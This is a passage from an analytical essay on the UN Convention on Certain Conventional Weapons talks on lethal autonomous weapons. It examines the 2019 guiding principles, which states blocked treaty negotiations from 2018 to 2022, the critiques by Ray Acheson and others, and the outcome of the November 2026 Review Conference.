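The wording on law is also less one-sided than Acheson's list of omissions suggests. Acheson reported on 21 August that Russia had objected to references to any international law other than international humanitarian law (IHL). Despite this, the adopted phrase is "applicable international law, in particular IHL". That can include human rights law wherever it applies, though governments can still disagree about where that is.

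### Endorsement and reception

The parties met from 13 to 15 November 2019. Wareham and Kantack (2020), in *Report on Activities*, list 91 countries in attendance, 83 of them parties to the treaty. Delegates bargained hard over how many days to meet in future and whether the GGE could "develop" a framework or only consider one. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Alarm bells ring on killer robots*, the meeting closed with alarm bells ringing in the building, part of the UN's cost-cutting measures against late-night talks.

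Acheson does not seem to have published any comment on the endorsement. The Campaign's delegation list names Katrin Geyer and Sylvie Ndongmo for WILPF at that meeting. Acheson's known criticisms therefore date from August, before the parties endorsed the principles.

Germany was delighted with the principles. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019) describes them as "red lines" and as "the first politically binding regulations" on lethal autonomous weapons, and traces many of them to the Franco-German draft declaration of 2018. This reading is very generous, because none of the principles bans a weapon, or a way of using one, that existing law doesn't already forbid, and states had expressly left the outcome of the talks open. The press release also credits the agreement to "125 participants", which is the number of parties to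 the treaty, not the number that attended.

On 26 September, seven weeks before the endorsement, foreign ministers backed the principles in New York under the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of countries that France and Germany had launched that April. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) points out that the ministers had put the same text under a new heading, which allowed France and Germany to argue that they had delivered the political declaration they promised. The French Foreign Ministry's *The Alliance for Multilateralism* (2020), updated in March 2026, still lists "11 Principles" on autonomous weapons among the group's initiatives.

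In *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomes the new principle on human-machine interaction and asks the GGE to settle which elements of human control the law and ethics require. It also asks whether a weapon designed to use force against people could be acceptable at all, which none of the principles addresses.

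In his commentary for Article 36, Richard Moyes went through the principles one at a time. He argued that principle (a) adds nothing, since no state had ever claimed that humanitarian law did not apply, and that its real effect is to draw attention away from human rights law. He thought (h) the most harmful. He argued that by referring to technology that helps in "upholding" compliance, states imply that their armed forces already comply, and so avoid saying what problem the technology would solve. He added that a commander can always comply with the law without such technology, by not attacking.

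Moyes viewed principle (c) more favorably than Acheson's account of the drafting would suggest, calling it a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He also defended the principle against treating machines as human. Some campaigners, he argued, write as if a weapon could fail to obey the law, when the law's duties fall on people. Acheson did this in August 2018, when reporting a view that fully autonomous weapons "would not be able to comply with international law". A better version of the claim is that people could not comply with the law while using such weapons.

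### Did the principles limit later discussion?

Acheson warned in September 2018 that governments can use documents like the guiding principles "to limit discussions". At first, the principles widened them. Their introduction acknowledged "potential challenges" to humanitarian law, so the chair added an agenda item on those challenges in 2019. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin credit the principles with all five of that year's agenda items, but the GGE had carried over the other four.

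The principles then "formed the basis of the group's work in 2020", according to SIPRI. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) calls them a foundation for future work and "a cohesive framework". That description would suit a government that wanted to go no further than the principles, but several states argued for a binding instrument while discussing them in September 2020, according to Human Rights Watch. SIPRI found that the proposals of 2022 also built on the principles.

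By May 2023 the GGE had gone beyond anything in the principles. The ICRC's *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) describes the result as "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations". The reference to human control, which the four governments had deleted in 2019, also came back in the rolling text and in the report of September 2026.

The evidence better supports a different worry, that governments would offer the principles as a substitute for rules. In August 2019, Asaro reminded the chair that the principles "were never meant to be a goal or outcome", but three months later Germany called them regulations. Even so, Germany said in its statement that its objective was still a worldwide ban.

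Acheson's warning also overlooks how agreed text can help those who want more. In August 2019 Acheson criticised Russia for trying to "walk back agreed language from previous outcomes". Acheson could make that objection only because states had put their earlier agreements in writing.

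## Who blocked treaty negotiations, and how well does Acheson's explanation hold up?

To block treaty negotiations, opponents only had to keep them out of the GGE's mandate, and under the consensus rule one objection was enough. They did this in 2018, 2021 and 2022, though the governments involved differed slightly each time.

### The refusals of 2018, 2021 and 2022

In August 2018 Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked both treaty negotiations and the Franco-German declaration. Acheson reported that they called concrete action "premature" and wanted the CCW to explore the weapons' potential "benefits". The GGE kept its existing mandate to explore options.

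The 2021 talks failed despite much more preparation. The GGE met for 20 days that year, more than ever before, according to Bruun's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that December's Review Conference adopt a political declaration and a mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States argued that the declaration went too far, and the United States also worried that "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

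The GGE finished on 8 December without recommending any mandate. Delegates then worked out a compromise in private, which the Review Conference adopted the following week. The compromise let the GGE "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and allowed ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations wanted 15 or 20. Acheson reported that nearly every delegation that spoke about the text regretted its lack of ambition. Austria said it was not convinced that something was better than nothing, and Palestine argued that delay was not neutral, because it gave weapons developers time to keep working.

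The GGE's next session opened on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin's SIPRI chapter on that year, reports that Russia asked to postpone the session, arguing among other things that sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument, the Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, turned the session into an informal meeting, to which the normal rules of procedure did not apply. States could then discuss one another's proposals while the Russian delegation mostly stayed silent.

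In July Russia argued that the GGE's report could not reflect the March discussions because they had been informal. Acheson (2022) writes in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* that Russia also wanted the report to state that nobody had objected to the informal format, although almost every other participant had spent two days objecting to it. The American delegation suggested explaining in the report that Russia had blocked the agenda, but Russia objected to that as well.

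Russia, with India's support, also tried to exclude civil society that week. The final meeting, on 29 July, resumed after 5 p.m., so the chair had to release the interpreters and move everyone to another room. Russia argued that this made the meeting informal and asked NGOs to leave. Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, names eleven governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, that defended the NGOs' right to stay, and the chair let the NGOs stay. Acheson had a stake in this dispute because WILPF was one of the NGOs, but Boulanin confirms that Russia kept raising procedural points about civil society and that most delegations rejected them.

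The chair's draft report had covered limits on the weapons, the human involvement that the law requires, and state responsibility, but the adopted version had little substance. It briefly described the types of proposal, affirmed humanitarian law and recommended that discussion "intensify" in 2023. Russia insisted on ten days of meetings the next year, although 20 had wide support, so the parties were left to settle the number at their November meeting. After that meeting, Reaching Critical Will's *Procedural tyranny continues at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* criticized the CCW for becoming "a one-state forum".

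### Interests, vetoes and bias

Acheson explains the deadlock most fully in the editorial of 22 August 2019. Acheson argues that a handful of countries are already developing autonomous weapons and want to continue, so they stall any process that might restrict them. The consensus rule lets each of them veto any decision, including whether to mention a concept such as human control in a report. Acheson adds that chairs take military powers more seriously than other states and work harder to accommodate them, and that draft texts reflect Western positions better than those of the rest of the world.

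The evidence for this bias comes from the same week. When Russia wanted to change words in every paragraph of the draft conclusions, the text went up on a screen with its proposals in track changes. But Ireland and South Africa got no answer when they asked about the deleted sentence on gender and racial bias.

The veto can explain this contrast without any bias towards military powers. The chair needed Russia's consent to finish the report, and Russia was clearly willing to withhold it. Ireland and South Africa were unlikely to block the whole report over one sentence. To show a separate bias, Acheson would need a case in which a small state threatened to block and the chair ignored it. The evidence from 2018 points against such a bias, since six Latin American governments kept the word "benefits" out of the principles by refusing to accept it.

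The example supports a Western bias even less, because Ireland is a Western state and Russia, in this setting, is not. Acheson's other evidence is that the chair defended national weapon reviews, an idea mainly from western European countries, while "human control" disappeared despite broader support. But states had already agreed on weapon reviews in the 2018 principles, which gave the chair a procedural reason to keep them. Austria, a Western state, was also among those trying to restore "human control".

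By December 2021, Acheson blamed the chairs much less, writing that the problem in both the GGE and the Review Conference was a "handful of heavily militarised states", not whoever was facilitating the work. Damico's decisions in 2022 fit this view, because he found a way around Russia in March and overruled it on the NGOs in July.

### How independent is SIPRI's account?

SIPRI's two chapters broadly match Acheson's account of who obstructed the talks, but they are an independent check on it only where they use sources other than Acheson's reporting. Bruun relies on UN audio recordings, working papers and official documents. Boulanin uses some of these but cites the *CCW Report* for several of the points that matter most here.

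| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate in 2021 | Bruun | Russia's written commentary and a UN recording |
| A few states misused the veto in 2021 | Bruun | A joint statement by 16 states |
| The 2021 Review Conference left diplomats disillusioned | Boulanin | An interview with a Chilean diplomat and the conference's final document |
| Most delegations condemned Russia in March 2022 | Boulanin | UN Web TV |
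| Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India opposed most of the July 2022 draft | Boulanin | The *CCW Report* of 28 July 2022 |
| Many states thought Russia's reluctance politically motivated | Boulanin | Acheson's *Road to nowhere* |

The case against Russia is therefore strong even without Acheson's account. The joint statement is good evidence of how widely the frustration had spread, because 12 of its 16 signatories were Western governments, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The signatories wrote that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". They did not name Russia, but Boulanin identifies it as the target.

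The last row of the table is much weaker. *Road to nowhere* reports that many delegates found Russia's arguments against the NGOs invalid and contradictory, and it gives Acheson's own view that certain states will accept no limits on these weapons. Neither shows that many states attributed a political motive to Russia. SIPRI relies partly on Acheson for this point, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

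Boulanin blames India and Cuba, alongside Russia, for much of the failure in 2021. India fits Acheson's explanation, since it has one of the world's largest armed forces and Bruun lists it among the states that warned against premature regulation. Cuba doesn't fit, because it was calling for a ban in 2015 and Bruun lists it among the supporters of a binding instrument. Acheson (2022) reported in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that Cuba's delegation told the GGE in July 2022 that "there are no good weapons".

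One possible explanation is that Cuba found the drafts too weak. That same day it criticised both Russia's paper and the one from seven European governments for neglecting the responsibility of states. Because decisions require consensus, a government that wants a stronger text can hold up a draft as effectively as one that wants no text at all. Cuba may also have sided with Russia for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons, which would explain why it repeated some of Russia's procedural complaints.

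The evidence on Cuba is thin, however. Bruun does not list it among the 2021 objectors. For 2022, Boulanin cites the 28 July edition, where Acheson's editorial names Russia and India but not Cuba. The detail about Cuba must therefore come from another article in that edition or from Boulanin's own observation.

### What would show motive?

Recordings and drafts can establish that a delegation objected, but not why. In 2019 Acheson supported the claim about motive by citing British and American military plans. Britain had issued a call for proposals on "unmanned autonomous military systems" a week earlier, and Pentagon officials had talked about weapons that operate without a person following through. These plans show that the two governments had something to lose from a treaty. The British call is weaker evidence than the American remarks, because an unmanned military system isn't necessarily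 a weapon.

These governments could also want the weapons and still believe the reasons they gave. An American official may want autonomous weapons and oppose a ban because the weapons seem more precise. The head of the American delegation said repeatedly in 2022 that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the content of the rules before deciding whether to make them binding. This could be a delaying tactic or a sincere view about how to negotiate. Acheson has no internal instructions and no example of a government changing its position when its weapons programme changed, either of which would help to settle the question.

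Russia's behaviour on other subjects suggests a broader motive than protecting one kind of weapon. By Acheson's account, in December 2021 it objected to mere references to explosive weapons and cluster munitions, and in July 2022 it was also trying to keep dozens of NGOs out of UN talks on cybersecurity in New York. Russia may dislike new humanitarian rules in general, or civil society's part in making them, which would explain its conduct in the GGE even if it had no autonomous weapons.

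The veto makes motives harder to see because only one state has to use it. While Russia objects, other opponents can keep quiet or even look helpful, as the United States did over the NGOs in July 2022, and nobody learns whether they would have blocked the text themselves. "A handful of states" and "a one-state forum" can both accurately describe the same meeting, since several states may be unwilling to accept a text when only one has to reject it.

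### Should treaty supporters leave the CCW?

Acheson's remedy, moving the work to another forum, follows from the consensus rule and would make sense whatever the blockers' motives. In September 2018 Acheson asked whether the UN General Assembly or another forum might do better. In *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference* (14 December 2021), Acheson described the choice as making progress at the conference or accepting that the work would have to move elsewhere. *Road to nowhere* called the CCW "the least appropriate forum" for the subject.

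The models are the treaties on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Willing states negotiated each one in a process that no single opponent could veto, with civil society taking part. Boulanin reports that Chile and Mexico also thought an effective ban would have to come from outside the CCW, while France, India and the United States still considered it the right place.

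The American delegation defended consensus at the 2021 Review Conference, arguing that disappointment is not failure and that multilateralism means states recognise their differences and "keep working until we can achieve consensus". Acheson replied that what Russia was doing that week was "bullying", and that the CCW's outcomes are rarely compromises because only the majority gives way. Palestine had made a better reply earlier that month, when it pointed out that many of the states that call the CCW the only appropriate forum also refuse to negotiate there (Acheson, 2021, *Good faith and ambition need apply*). This reply is better because asking for patience is reasonable only if the talks could eventually lead to negotiations.

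A more serious objection is that a treaty made without the main military powers would not bind them. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined any of Acheson's three model treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the one on nuclear weapons. If the aim is to restrain the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, a treaty without them could fail.

The CCW has a similar problem, though, because its parties choose which protocols to accept. Even a protocol adopted by consensus would bind Russia only if Russia agreed to be bound. Under consensus, the military powers help write the text and might therefore join it, but they can also block it. An outside treaty can also attract some reluctant states. France and the United Kingdom, which Acheson listed in 2019 among the opponents of "human control", both belong to the landmine and cluster munition treaties. On that record, moving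 negotiations out of the CCW would probably produce a stronger treaty that includes some important military powers, but not Russia or the United States.

Few governments were ready to make that choice in 2022. That October, Austria delivered a statement on autonomous weapons to a General Assembly committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States. The statement made clear that the immediate aim was not to start a process outside the CCW.

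### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference was the best test yet of whether the CCW could produce negotiations. Nearly 100 states supported a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch considered even the GGE's weakened September report "a sufficient foundation" for starting work on such an instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate.

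*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the account is second-hand information from closed meetings. According to Løvold, Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on.

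Treaty supporters made concessions through Friday night, accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding elements in place of a "protocol". At about 2 a.m., the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. The head of its delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, the decision came from Moscow, but that doesn't explain why it was made.

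News reports support the outline of this account. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) described Russia as one of the countries stalling on Friday. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. A Swissinfo report, partly reproduced by Ziegler, also counted the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Both powers therefore resisted binding rules, but in Løvold's account Russia held out over the last few words.

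The decision, as Løvold quotes it, is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE has until 2028 to do this, and states have not settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. Acheson does not seem to have published an assessment of the result, although Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* had invited readers to subscribe to the *CCW Report* for the meeting.

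Those who see progress can point to the GGE's successive mandates, which went from elaborating "possible measures" after 2021 to formulating "elements of an instrument" after 2023 and now to producing the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the proceedings, called this "a significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could also look half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

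Campaigners read the same sentence as a defeat. Beatrice Fihn, Acheson's former colleague and the founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Løvold concluded that governments serious about legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, as Acheson had been urging since 2019. Russia and the United States can take part in the drafting without accepting that it will lead to a treaty, and either can still refuse a binding protocol in 2028.
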